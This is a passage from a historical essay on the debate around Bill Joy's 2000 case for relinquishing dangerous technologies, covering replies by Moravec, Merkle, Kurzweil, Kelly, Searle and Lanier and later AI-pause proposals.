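Joy's claim that "knowledge alone" would be enough was too strong for the 1990s. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with a great deal of money and several trained scientists, tried to make weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin but apparently killed nobody with them. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people with sarin, a chemical that does not copy itself. The obstacles have since shrunk. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. The team members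 were experienced virologists, so the result supports Joy's claim better for small groups of experts than for angry amateurs.

Joy considered building defences and rejected the idea. Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would act as an immune system for the whole biosphere. Joy objected that such a shield could attack the biosphere itself, as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body. He also thought that nobody could build defences in time, so he saw relinquishment as the only remaining option.

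Joy's model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without asking anything in return. The government reasoned that the weapons were hard to invent but easy to copy, so inventing them would only arm its enemies. Treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy admitted that his own proposal would be harder to enforce. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for sale, and the same work could serve military or commercial purposes. Inspectors would need to see companies' secrets and computer networks, which would somewhat reduce everyone's privacy. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

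The biological weapons treaty is a worse precedent than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspection system. Negotiators spent years designing one, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect its companies' secrets. Joy had foreseen in 2000 that inspections would conflict with protecting such secrets.

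The listener remembered few details of the remedy from the talk itself, apart from arms control and a single mention of strict corporate liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product does even if it took reasonable care. This might make companies more careful about accidents, but it would do little about a lone attacker with no money or a disaster whose damage exceeded the company's assets.

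### Immune systems and dynamite

Moravec began his reply with the spread of dynamite, then drew an analogy with evolution. The first organisms that could copy themselves had no immune systems, he said, but defences evolved after some organisms began to eat others. He thought societies developed defences in the same way. He expected the first engineered disease to come from a well-funded military laboratory, and allowed that it might do considerable damage before the world mobilised against it. He suggested that nanotechnology might then cancel out biotechnology, and that people who had uploaded themselves into machines would have nothing to fear from germs. He said that sorting good uses from bad would happen partly by trial and error.

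The dynamite example misses Joy's point. Moravec said that dynamite in a sense reproduces itself, because people pass on the recipe. But someone still has to make each stick, and a stick destroys only what is near it.

The immune system is a better comparison, though less comforting than Moravec made it sound. Immune systems evolved because organisms without them died. Evolution can work this way because some other lineage usually survives, but trial and error is a poor method where a single error could kill everyone. The thousand defenders Moravec expected for every attacker also need time. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19, and hundreds of laboratories set to work. Almost eleven months passed before any government authorised a fully tested vaccine. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths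 by the end of 2021. The defence came, as Moravec had said it would, and faster than for any earlier disease, but a germ designed to kill quickly would have left less time.

His argument was weaker when he put the chance of stopping the technologies at "essentially zero". He relied first on Joy's own point that people could do the work on a small scale without special materials, which does make a ban hard to enforce. He also cited competition between firms, but that doesn't explain why research that brings in no money couldn't be stopped. Biologists had also voluntarily stopped some of their own DNA research in the 1970s, a moratorium that the physicist Freeman Dyson praised in a letter to Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000), which devoted most of its July column to Joy's article. In another letter, Larry Smarr, a computer scientist at the University of California at San Diego, recalled the meeting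 at Asilomar, California, where the biologists agreed on rules for containing the experiments. He thought the public had trusted the field more afterwards. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, could not understand Joy's complaint that new technology had no brakes, and said he more often wondered where the gas pedals were.

The biologists' example only partly supports Joy's argument. They paused for a year or two, wrote safety rules and went back to work, and genetic engineering became a large industry.

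### Merkle's broadcast architecture

Merkle wanted to go faster. The Integrity Papers paraphrase him as saying that the world is tough and that responsible people have to get there first, or someone with a different view of the world will. He and Joy sat side by side and clashed several times. Joy asked him whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive, but Merkle avoided the question. A second listener, who thought Merkle was right about the technology, also complained that he answered Joy with wisecracks.

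One of the wisecracks did contain an argument. When Joy described runaway machines, Merkle asked whether they would use the broadcast architecture or some other one. He then asked who in the audience had heard of the broadcast architecture, and hardly anyone raised a hand.

In a broadcast architecture, tiny machines receive the instructions for copying themselves from outside, one step at a time, and stop when the signal stops. A bacterium that escapes from a laboratory can multiply because every cell has its own complete DNA, but an escaped machine would have no instructions to follow. *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil 2000), a reply to Joy in the trade magazine *Interactive Week*, describes a central secure server that would send the instructions and block unwanted copying. Kurzweil pointed out that living things cannot work this way, and counted this as one respect in which nanotechnology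 could be safer than biotechnology.

The second listener was not convinced. He thought storing the instructions inside each machine would be cheap, so cost would not push designers towards the safer design. It would be simpler to build machines that do one job a set number of times and then fall apart. And a machine that follows broadcast instructions will also follow bad ones if somebody finds a hole in its security.

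The design addresses Joy's fear of a laboratory accident but not his fear of deliberate attack, because an attacker would build machines that carry their own instructions. To prevent that, governments would have to ban the unsafe design and find anyone who built it anyway, which is relinquishment, with all the inspection problems Joy had described.

Merkle later made his case against relinquishment more precisely in an interview with *Ubiquity*, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM* quotes him as saying that a ban must be completely effective to be effective at all, because if 99.99 per cent of people obey it, the remaining 0.01 per cent will develop the technology. This assumes that the few who disobey could develop it without the others' papers, tools and suppliers. Usually they would take much longer, if they succeeded at all, so an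 imperfect ban can still buy time.

Merkle's argument is strongest when a small group needs very little help, as Joy said was true of the new technologies. As it becomes easier to make a plague in a basement, there is more reason to want a ban but less chance of enforcing it. Neither Joy's article nor Merkle's alternative solves this problem, since having responsible people develop the technology first makes no one safer if attack is easier than defence. Glenn Reynolds, a law professor on the board of Foresight Institute, came nearer to answering the question Merkle had avoided. He suggested that dangerous uses of nanotechnology might have the advantage only in its early days, and that Joy's real problem might be too little technology. That is a reason to get through the early days quickly, but it wouldn't help if something irreversible happened during them.

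### A 30 to 50 per cent chance of extinction

The second listener believed Joy had put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 per cent, on top of all the other horrible outcomes that were likely. Transcripts survive for only two of the talks, and Joy's is not one of them, so the figure rests on the listener's memory. Joy was very probably repeating two estimates he had quoted in his article. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil had given humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which means a risk below 50 per cent. Joy then remarked in the article that neither estimate included the many horrid outcomes short of extinction, the same qualification the listener remembered.

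Leslie's and Kurzweil's estimates of the risk of extinction also aren't directly comparable. Leslie's, from his 1996 book *The End of the World*, was for the next five centuries and included every cause he could think of. Kurzweil gave no period, and he said that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Both figures were personal judgements. The listener noticed that nobody else on the panel seemed to think extinction impossible, though they disagreed with Joy about what to do.

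### Kelly's teenagers and aliens

Kelly was less worried than Joy because he thought new species rarely replace old ones. He answered the fear that people would lose control by agreeing with Moravec that robots would be the children of human minds, and he reminded the audience that parents raise children in order to let them go. He proposed a law that a technology's power is proportional to how far it is out of control. He concluded that people should train their machines to be good citizens and expect times when they could not control them. The audience applauded the part about good citizens.

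Kelly also said that artificial intelligence was another name for extraterrestrial intelligence, and that nobody needed to wait for a signal from space because engineers were about to make the aliens themselves. In the written version of the talk, he said that people who expected an artificial human were "way off" and that most of the new minds would be as unlike people as a calculator or a dolphin. He saw no reason to copy human intelligence when people could already make humans easily.

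These two ideas conflict. Parents can raise good citizens largely because children are born with the same needs and feelings as their parents and want their approval. Kelly gave no reason to expect this of an alien, and Joy had already written that the robots "would in no sense be our children". Kelly also said that robots would value humans as humans value other creatures, which is not very reassuring given how humans treat most other creatures.

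In his letter to Wired that summer, he made a more practical proposal. The makers of each new technology should publish what they expected it to do in five years, ten years and a generation, and others should later compare those forecasts with what happened. He expected the first forecasts to be far off, but hoped people would get better at forecasting if society rewarded the best forecasts.

Frank Drake spoke only about extraterrestrials. He described how far radio searches were from covering the whole sky, and showed a cartoon in which an alien corrects his equation for the number of civilisations in the galaxy. Neither of the listeners who described his talk recorded him giving a view on relinquishment.

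### Kurzweil's joke and his concession

Late in the afternoon, Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy announced that he would stop developing all software and hardware because of the harm it might do. Everyone laughed except Joy, who sat there hurt, according to a sympathetic account in The Integrity Papers. Within half an hour, just before the end, Kurzweil conceded that pushing ahead with everything at full speed was probably naive and that some caution was wise.

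Kurzweil's later writing supports the listener's account. In his October article, he said he often ended up defending Joy because so many critics thought the technologies were impossible. He objected only to giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology was the result of thousands of separate projects to make things smaller, so there was no single effort to stop, and that a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave terrorists with the expertise. He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as bans on machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment and on machines that carry their own copying instructions.

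Joy had written of giving up "certain kinds of knowledge" and never proposed to end nanotechnology as a whole. But he never said which kinds, so Kurzweil's broad reading was understandable. Once both had retreated from the extremes, they disagreed mainly about how much to ban. Vinge liked Kurzweil's approach and added a useful test in his own letter to Wired, writing that it is probably a bad idea to relinquish anything the enforcers would have to keep using.

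Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences work. These self-copying programs had not existed a few decades earlier, and people had feared they would destroy the networks, but he estimated their damage at much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers. He did not show how he got that figure. He expected people to respond far more strongly to something lethal, and fewer people to release it. Both points are fair, but in May 2000, between the symposium and his article, the ILOVEYOU worm spread to millions of computers within days, before most users had any protection against it. Antivirus firms then wrote their updates, and owners could repair their machines. The damage was small because almost all of it was reversible, which would not be true of a plague.

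### How the audience and the readers took it

The audience at Stanford mostly enjoyed the optimists. Jeff Davis, a transhumanist in the audience, wrote on the movement's mailing list that Joy seemed "in something of a funk" and that people forgot his gloomy message the instant he finished speaking. Joy got his one big laugh when Hofstadter asked him about software. According to a Wired News report that Damien Broderick quoted on the list, Joy said that the size of operating systems followed Moore's law while their function stayed fixed. Davis remembered a ruder version and took it as a dig at Microsoft. In both versions, Joy was making Holland's point that software had not kept up with chips.

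The Integrity Papers report that listeners surrounded Joy in the hallway for most of an hour after the event. Hofstadter told their author that he had heard nothing new that day of the kind he was looking for.

The transhumanists also had complaints about their own side. The listener who agreed with Merkle called him a brilliant researcher but a rotten public spokesman, and found the opening talks by Kurzweil and Moravec quite boring. A bigger disappointment came in June, when *Wired* printed about ten pages of replies to Joy from 85 readers. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a message to the mailing list, expressed surprise that most of the replies were favourable to him, since the list's own members had criticised him harshly. It predicted that every interest group would start calling for its opponents' technologies to be relinquished.

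The number of letters is weak evidence of scientific opinion, because the magazine had published the article and chose which letters to print. The replies from scientists are more informative. Two Nobel laureates, the chemist Harold Kroto and the physicist Melvin Schwartz, shared Joy's worry, but Kroto recommended educating policymakers and the public, and Schwartz asked for a discussion. Neither mentioned relinquishment. Dyson thought the real danger was biotechnology, not nanotechnology, and that Joy's article was more likely to create distrust between the two sides than the trust that regulation needed. Gregory Stock, of the medical school at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that people would never agree to give up advanced technology without a disaster first, so only a worldwide totalitarian government could seriously delay it. Jim Gray, a leading database researcher at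 Microsoft, thought the problem might have no solution.

### Replies in print

The longer replies came mostly from people who already had a stake in the technologies. Max More, a philosopher and leading transhumanist, appreciated Joy's courage but complained in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that Joy had not read the people who had been thinking about these dangers for years. The complaint is partly unfair, as Joy had reread Drexler's chapters on the dangers and discussed the defences Drexler proposed. Toth-Fejel (2000), in *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, expected humanity to "muddle through with only a few major catastrophes".

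John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the historian Paul Duguid raised a different objection. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, which the American Association for the Advancement of Science reprinted in its 2001 policy yearbook, they accused Joy of tunnel vision for projecting the technologies forward without considering the governments, courts, markets and protest movements that would change their course. Their best example was genetically modified food. It had looked unstoppable only a year earlier, but then consumers began boycotts and the seed company Monsanto suspended its work on sterile seeds.

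Monsanto's decision to stop counts against Moravec at least as much as against Joy, because the company had strong competitive reasons to continue. It also shows a limit of ordinary social pressure, since a boycott can work against a company's maize but not against a germ that someone has released.

Joy and Kurzweil debated again on 7 December 2001 in *FUTURE SHOCK* (2001), a discussion filmed by the Hoover Institution. That autumn someone had posted anthrax spores to journalists and two senators, and five people had died. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory who had acted alone. If so, Joy was right that one person could carry out such an attack, and Moravec was right about the kind of laboratory it would come from. However, anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the attack lacked the self-replication that Joy feared most.

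### Joy's argument and the proposals to pause AI

Recent proposals to pause or ban advanced AI reach a conclusion much like Joy's, but mostly for different reasons. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and questioned whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". In October 2025 it called in a statement for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The fear in both documents is that machines will escape the control of the organisations that build them. Joy shared this fear, which he took from Kurzweil and Moravec, but his own contribution was the argument about individuals with dangerous knowledge.

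The difference affects whether anyone could enforce a ban. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which come from very few factories and sit in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. That makes advanced AI more like uranium than like the plague Joy feared someone could make in a basement. A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 relies on this by limiting the computing used for training and tracking the chips. Merkle's objection about the 0.01 per cent is much weaker if that group can't get the chips.

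It regains some force over time. Anyone can copy a trained model, as Kurzweil had said of his speech recognition software. If the computing needed for a given level of performance kept halving about every eight months, it would fall by a factor of about 30,000 in ten years, and a limit on large clusters of chips would no longer prevent the work it was meant to stop. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods, so on this point its drafters, like Joy, would have people give up a kind of knowledge.

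## Two critics in print: John Searle and Jaron Lanier

Hofstadter had left out anyone who thought a computer could never have a mind, and Holland had only a few minutes for his complaint that software had not kept up with chips. Two critics made these objections at length in print. John Searle, the philosopher who had told Kurzweil in a hotel bar that robots could not be conscious, reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books of 8 April 1999. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and a pioneer of virtual reality, published an essay in September 2000 on Edge, a website where scientists and writers answer one another.

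### The Chinese room

Searle left Kurzweil's curves undisputed and assumed for the sake of argument that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted. He argued that this had no bearing on whether they would understand or experience anything.

Searle's argument dates from 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he thought a good way to test a theory that some procedure creates understanding was to imagine carrying out the procedure oneself. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The characters mean nothing to him, but the book tells him which ones to pass back. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, and the people outside conclude that he knows Chinese, though he still doesn't understand a word. Following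 the rules is all a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that a computer can't come to understand Chinese just by running one.

In the review he applied the same test to Deep Blue. The machine examined 200 million positions a second, gave each final position a score based on about 8,000 factors, and chose the move that led to the best score. A man who had never heard of chess could follow the same rules with meaningless symbols and win. Kasparov was thinking about chess, Searle wrote, while Deep Blue's symbols could just as well have stood for baseball plays or dance steps.

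Searle thought Kurzweil had confused simulating a process with reproducing it. He argued that brains cause consciousness through particular biological processes, and that a computer model of those processes would no more be conscious than a perfect model of a stomach would digest a pizza. A faster computer would only run the model faster, so he called the growth of computing power "irrelevant" to consciousness. He also argued that the man in the room could carry out any computation a neural network can, because an ordinary computer can do the same. That argument applies to today's language models, which are neural networks running on ordinary chips.

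Searle accepted that something other than living tissue might be conscious. The brain is a machine, he wrote, and an artificial brain might work if it had the same power to cause consciousness. But people had built artificial hearts by finding out how hearts work, and nobody had much idea how brains produce consciousness.

### Kurzweil's letter

On 20 May The New York Review of Books printed a letter from Kurzweil with Searle's answer. Kurzweil complained that Searle had barely mentioned his main thesis, the plan to take the software from the brain. He also argued that the man in Searle's room was only the central processor, one small part of a system. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote. He said the understanding was spread across the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make.

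Moravec (1999) made a similar argument to the editor in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*. He estimated that the man would need perhaps 50,000 years of rote work for each second of intelligent conversation, and argued that the understanding lay in the changing pattern of symbols on the man's mountain of paper. His estimate is close to what OpenAI's GPT-3 would require. The model does about 350 billion arithmetic operations for each piece of a word it produces, which would take a man doing one a second without sleep about 11,000 years. A second of speech contains three or four such pieces, so it would take him about 33,000 to 44,000 years.

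Searle answered that he had never supposed a man could really do it. He argued that the man doesn't understand because he has no way to get from the symbols to their meanings, and neither does the whole system. His original paper had responded to the idea that the system understands by having the man memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system is then inside the man, and he still knows no Chinese. Searle's opponents usually reply that this would create a second mind in the man's head, which he wouldn't be aware of.

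The scale matters more than Searle allowed. His argument depends on the reader feeling sure that nothing in the room understands, and people get that feeling by picturing one man and one book. Nobody has reliable intuitions about a process that takes 50,000 years to produce one second of talk. But Kurzweil's claim in his letter that a competent questioner would quickly unmask a program that did not understand is also weak, because it assumes that understanding always shows in behaviour, which Searle denies.

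In response to the pizza example, Kurzweil said he meant a "functionally equivalent re-creation", not a simulation or the original. An artificial stomach, he argued, can digest. Searle replied that the phrase only hid the problem. His pocket calculator was equivalent to him in producing answers, but it did not have the thoughts that go with doing sums.

The comparison with digestion may be unfair, though. Digestion changes food chemically, and a simulation only describes that change, whereas a computer that simulates a pocket calculator really does produce the sum. If understanding is more like adding than like digesting, a good enough simulation would understand. Searle argued in his review that even the adding isn't in the machine, which contains only changing voltages. These count as arithmetic because people read them that way, much as paper counts as money because people treat it as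 money. Moravec answered in his letter that a machine able to attribute beliefs and feelings to others could also attribute them to itself, and would then need no outside observer. This will persuade only readers who already accept that a pattern in a machine can count as attributing beliefs or feelings.

Searle and Kurzweil disagreed about a fairly narrow premise. Both thought that the brain is a physical machine, that something made of other materials could in principle be conscious, and that speed alone was not enough for consciousness. Kurzweil thought that reproducing the brain's pattern of information processing would reproduce the mind, whatever the hardware. Searle thought the pattern did not guarantee a mind, because the mind might depend on the brain's physical workings.

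Searle admitted that he couldn't prove a computer was not conscious, any more than he could prove that his chair was not. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Singularity*, said that no machine could test for consciousness unless its builders had put philosophical assumptions into it.

So Searle's objection does not challenge the forecast that machines will outperform people, but it matters a great deal for uploading. If he is right, a person whose brain is scanned and whose body is destroyed dies and leaves behind a program that talks like them. The objection also weakens Kurzweil's forecast that people would come to accept machines' claims to be conscious, since Searle, as he pointed out, could already program his computer to print "I am conscious". *IEEE Spectrum* returned to the question in 2008.

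### The 2002 collection

The exchange continued in *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, a 2002 book that leaned the opposite way from Hofstadter's panel. Its publisher, the Discovery Institute, is best known for promoting intelligent design, the claim that evolution cannot account for living things without a designer. The book's editor, Jay Richards, had a doctorate in philosophy and theology and a senior post at the institute, according to ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat*, an online discussion of the book.

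The book reprinted Searle's review and included a longer reply from Kurzweil. Amara Angelica posted part of that reply to the transhumanists' mailing list in July 2001. Kurzweil took Searle's sentences about computers shuffling meaningless symbols and replaced the symbols with the brain's chemical signals. He argued that the signals mean nothing by themselves either, so by the same reasoning the brain understands nothing. This is a good reply to the idea that meaningless parts can't add up to a whole that understands, but it doesn't answer Searle's other claim, that the brain's chemistry does something a model of the chemistry would not.

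Other contributors disagreed with Kurzweil for different reasons. In *The Primacy of the First Person*, Dembski recalled that his chapter was a shortened magazine article attacking materialist accounts of the mind, written for readers he expected to agree with him. Searle was a materialist of sorts, so he and Dembski could not both be right. Thomas Ray, a biologist who had built a computer world in which self-copying programs evolved, was the contributor whose field came closest to the forecast. He accepted that machines might become intelligent but doubted that engineers could achieve this by copying brains, because computers and brain tissue work so differently. He expected any machine intelligence to be alien, as Kelly had at Stanford.

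### Lanier's cybernetic totalists

Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, called many of his own friends and colleagues "cybernetic totalists". He said they believed that patterns of information were the best way to understand reality, and that people were only such patterns. They thought subjective experience was an illusion or a side effect, and that something like Darwin's theory explained all creativity and culture. They also expected Moore's law to make computers better as well as faster. These five beliefs led to a sixth, that computers would soon gain control over matter and life, perhaps by about 2020. He traced this outlook through a series of books that began gently with Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and became harsher with Kurzweil's.

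In part of the essay, Lanier attacked the Turing test. He argued that a machine may pass because it has become smarter or because the person judging it has become stupider. His example was Americans who borrowed money they did not need so that a simple program would give them a good credit rating.

Lanier's main technical claim does not depend on any of this, and he asked readers to judge it separately. He thought that in thirty years a computer a million times as fast as his own might be a cheap consumer product, and perhaps would match a brain. But he argued that programmers were not getting much better at writing software. Ten years earlier, a program on his laptop had needed an hour to index all his files. In 2000, on a far faster laptop, the job ran overnight.

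He gave several causes. Doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the work. Parts of a computer also improve at different rates, and in his laptop the disk's capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connection that read it. He was most concerned with what he called brittleness. Software "breaks before it bends", so one small mismatch can stop the whole program. Large programs accumulate old code that nobody dares to change, and each new piece has to fit all the old ones, a problem that programmers make worse when they hurry.

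If this continued, Lanier expected that looking after computers would take up almost everyone's working life, creating "a planet of helpdesks". He wrote that Windows would crash just as superintelligent robots were about to consume humanity.

In November Lanier added *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), after the two had spoken one after the other at an event in Atlanta. He suspected Kurzweil of choosing milestones that fitted the curves. He wrote that a pessimist could as easily plot Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and the recent failures on Mars to argue that space exploration was ending. He also pointed to dinosaurs, whose trend toward larger size did not continue.

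### The replies on Edge

Edge published replies from more than a dozen people, including the physicists Freeman Dyson, Lee Smolin and Philip Anderson, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and Kelly. Willard McCarty, who ran a discussion list for humanities scholars, sent his readers excerpts from two of the replies.

The historian George Dyson, quoted at length in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices* (McCarty, 2000), agreed that the code was lousy and was delighted by it. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts, and Dyson thought it made no difference whether those parts were hardware or code. He expected bad code to push computing towards the methods of living cells, where molecules find one another by matching shapes and errors do little harm.

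Von Neumann's method doesn't carry over to software so easily. It uses many copies of a part and takes the majority answer, which works if the copies fail at different times, but copies of a program all contain the same mistake. On its first flight in 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 had a backup guidance computer that ran the same software as the main one. Both failed within a fraction of a second of each other, and the rocket was lost. Dyson's guess about the direction of computing was better. Today's language models find relevant parts of a text by comparing pieces for similarity, which is closer to matching shapes than to looking up an exact address.

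Daniel Dennett, the philosopher Lanier had attacked most directly, was harsher. He asked whether Lanier thought the totalists' dream was impossible, or possible and evil. The best reading he could find was that the dream was wrong, but that people who believed it would end up making something else evil. He also warned Lanier that the essay would attract admirers who knew nothing about technology. Jacques Du Pasquier, writing on the transhumanists' list, quoted a blunter line from Dennett: "Grow up and do some real criticism, worth responding to."

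Du Pasquier noted that in the same reply Dennett called it a foolish fantasy to expect cell repair to bring physical immortality soon, because life is far more complicated than that. Lanier had wondered in his essay why thinkers like Dennett, who held the earlier beliefs, never discussed the sixth. Dennett's reply is part of an answer, since a person can believe that people are a kind of machine and still think the forecasters' timelines are much too short.

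Brooks, who built robots at MIT, called Lanier a "closet Searlean", meaning that Lanier simply assumed a computer could never be conscious. The criticism is fair to some of the essay, since Lanier said his refusal to treat computers as fellow beings rested on faith, but it doesn't address his complaint about software. Harvey Blume wrote in The American Prospect that respondents haggled over practical details and ignored Lanier's warning against any theory meant to explain everything. On the transhumanists' list, Anders Sandberg was not much impressed by the essay but agreed that there was a lot of badly thought-out fluff about the technological future, including some of his own.

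### Kurzweil's six-year doubling

Kurzweil (2001) disputed the software claim in *One Half of an Argument*. He said large programs need not be fragile and cited the software that lands aircraft and monitors patients. He also said that anyone who thought old software was better should try using it. A speech recognition program with a 1,000-word vocabulary cost $5,000 in 1985, and by 2001 a far better one with 100,000 words cost $50.

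His aircraft example now needs a qualification. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software relied on a single faulty sensor. But flying has become very safe overall, with software doing more of the work, so he was right that people can make complex programs reliable when they are willing to pay for it.

He also estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, saying that three or four of his programmers could do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people a year or more 25 years earlier. At that rate, programmers would become 32 times as productive over thirty years, while computers, doubling in power every year, would become a billion times as powerful. These figures strongly support Lanier's argument that software improves far more slowly than hardware.

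Kurzweil replied that programmers would create intelligent software with self-organising methods, such as neural networks, and copy their design from the brain, rather than write it line by line. He pointed out that the human genome holds only about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, while a description of the brain's connections would take about a million times as much. He concluded that the genome must specify a process of growth and learning that fills in the rest, and that a small program could do the same, gaining complexity without the brittleness of explicit rules.

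### Lanier's claim in 2026

Kurzweil was right on this point. Engineers make language models by training them, and the training program can be short. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, written for teaching, has about 600 lines of code, not counting the standard tools it runs on, and can train a copy of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 with 124 million adjustable numbers. A larger model needs more data and more chips but hardly any more of the code that Lanier expected to fail as it grew. Kurzweil was wrong, though, to expect the design to come from the brain.

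Lanier had considered a very similar idea and rejected it. Some of his colleagues, he wrote, imagined that a neural network running on Linux would grow big enough to have an insight and rewrite the operating system beneath it. He answered that in every known example, a layer that can change quickly can't change very much. Large neural networks running on Linux now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 copies of the company's model Claude had written a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a chip. The compiler had 100,000 lines, cost about $20,000, and could build a working core of Linux.

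Carlini's account also contains the best evidence for Lanier. As the compiler grew, new features and bug fixes often broke parts that already worked, and he could not get the model to fix some of the remaining faults. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which can presumably manage larger programs. But the trouble came from the program's size, as Lanier had said it would, and it persisted even though a machine did the programming.

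Ordinary software is still brittle too. On 18 November 2025, many websites failed for about three hours because of a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the web's traffic. Engineers had changed the permissions on a database, which put duplicate entries into a file that a trained model used to recognise automated visitors. The file grew past a fixed limit, and the program that read it crashed instead of ignoring the extra entries. The fault was in a few lines of conventional code around the model, not in the model itself.

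Trained systems can also break suddenly, in a way Lanier did not foresee. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. Their program found that KataGo often failed to defend a ring-shaped group of its stones as an opponent surrounded it. A strong amateur learned the trick and won 14 games out of 15. Tom Tseng and colleagues later tried three ways to repair the weakness, but reported in 2025 that newly trained attackers beat all three. A programmer who finds a bug in ordinary code can usually see which line to change, but KataGo's mistake is spread over millions of numbers, and more training has so far changed the weakness without removing it.

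## Carnegie Mellon in October 2000: Moravec among his colleagues

Searle and Lanier judged the forecasts from outside robotics laboratories. Moravec's own colleagues got their chance to judge them on 19 October 2000, when Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh opened Newell-Simon Hall. The building honoured Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had helped found the field of artificial intelligence in the 1950s. Newell had died in 1992, but Simon, then 84, spoke at the one-day conference that marked the opening. The conference was about whether computers would help or hinder efforts to build a good world by 2050. Kurzweil and Moravec also spoke, and Joy appeared on tape.

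The Scientific American reporter called most of the speakers "true believers". They took it for granted that computers would match or surpass human reasoning within fifty years, and mainly argued over whether the machines would obey people or destroy them. Their agreement makes it hard to describe the forecasters as a few lone prophets in a doubting profession. Simon had a Nobel Prize in economics, and his colleague Raj Reddy had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on AI. The reporter added that nobody considered that such machines might never come, but the same article describes two speakers, Reddy and David Gelernter, giving reasons why they might not. Carnegie Mellon had been a centre of AI research from the start, so its guests, like Hofstadter's panel, were not a fair sample of scientists.

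Kurzweil repeated to a sympathetic audience that machines would match people by 2030. By 2050, he said, molecule-sized robots in the bloodstream would signal to the brain's neurons and create a complete virtual reality. Joy again called for checks on dangerous technology, saying that nobody would want everyone to have a nuclear weapon in the garage on a bad day. According to Foresight Institute's *kurzweil gelerntner joy face off*, which excerpts the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's report, he also asked for limits on the information individuals can get. Kurzweil answered that preventing what Joy feared would mean stopping practically all technological development. This was a harsher position than the one in his article of the same month, which accepted some narrow bans.

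Moravec gave a history of robots that began with Elsie, which the British scientist Grey Walter built around 1950 and which moved towards light and danced in front of a mirror. It ended with Xavier, a 1990s robot that could find its way down a corridor but might get stuck under the leaf of a potted plant and lose track of where it was. He still expected home robots by 2010. The reporter wasn't impressed, and wrote that a student could probably still earn a doctorate for a robot that loaded a dishwasher.

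### Simon's old forecast

The reporter also reminded readers that Simon had predicted in 1965 that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a person can do. That forecast was wrong, as was the one he made with Newell in 1958, that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, which took almost forty.

By 2000 Simon had become more careful. He said that people's task was to make the future, not to predict it, and that the villain in society was more often a human being than a computer. His one prediction was that robots would some day beat people in a full 90-minute soccer match, but he gave no year. He didn't think people would mind much. "We haven't stopped playing chess," he said, three years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

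Chess is a poor guide to what worried Joy and Moravec. People play it for pleasure, so they lose nothing when a machine plays better, but a firm has no reason to keep paying someone whose work a machine does better and more cheaply. Simon's 1965 forecast and Moravec's argument that robots would price people out were both about work.

### Reddy's argument about money

Reddy had founded the university's Robotics Institute with Angel Jordan and Tom Murrin (Carnegie Mellon Today, *Robotics Institute Founders Honored Oct. 13*). Scientific American quoted him as saying that none of Joy's, Kurzweil's or Moravec's predictions would come true, because he doubted that society would spend billions of dollars on robots that surpass people. In his full talk, published on Kurzweil's website as *Infinite Memory and Bandwidth* (KurzweilAI, 2001), he said the predictions would fail "not because they are incorrect"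 but because progress depends on research money, a qualification the magazine left out.

Reddy borrowed an estimate from John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name and had supervised both his and Moravec's doctorates at Stanford. In 1978 McCarthy had said that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", and that the project would come after the breakthroughs. Reddy thought that both the ideas and the money were missing. That year Congress had raised the health research budget by $2.3 billion but the budget for information technology research by only $125 million. He said venture capitalists wanted products they could sell soon.

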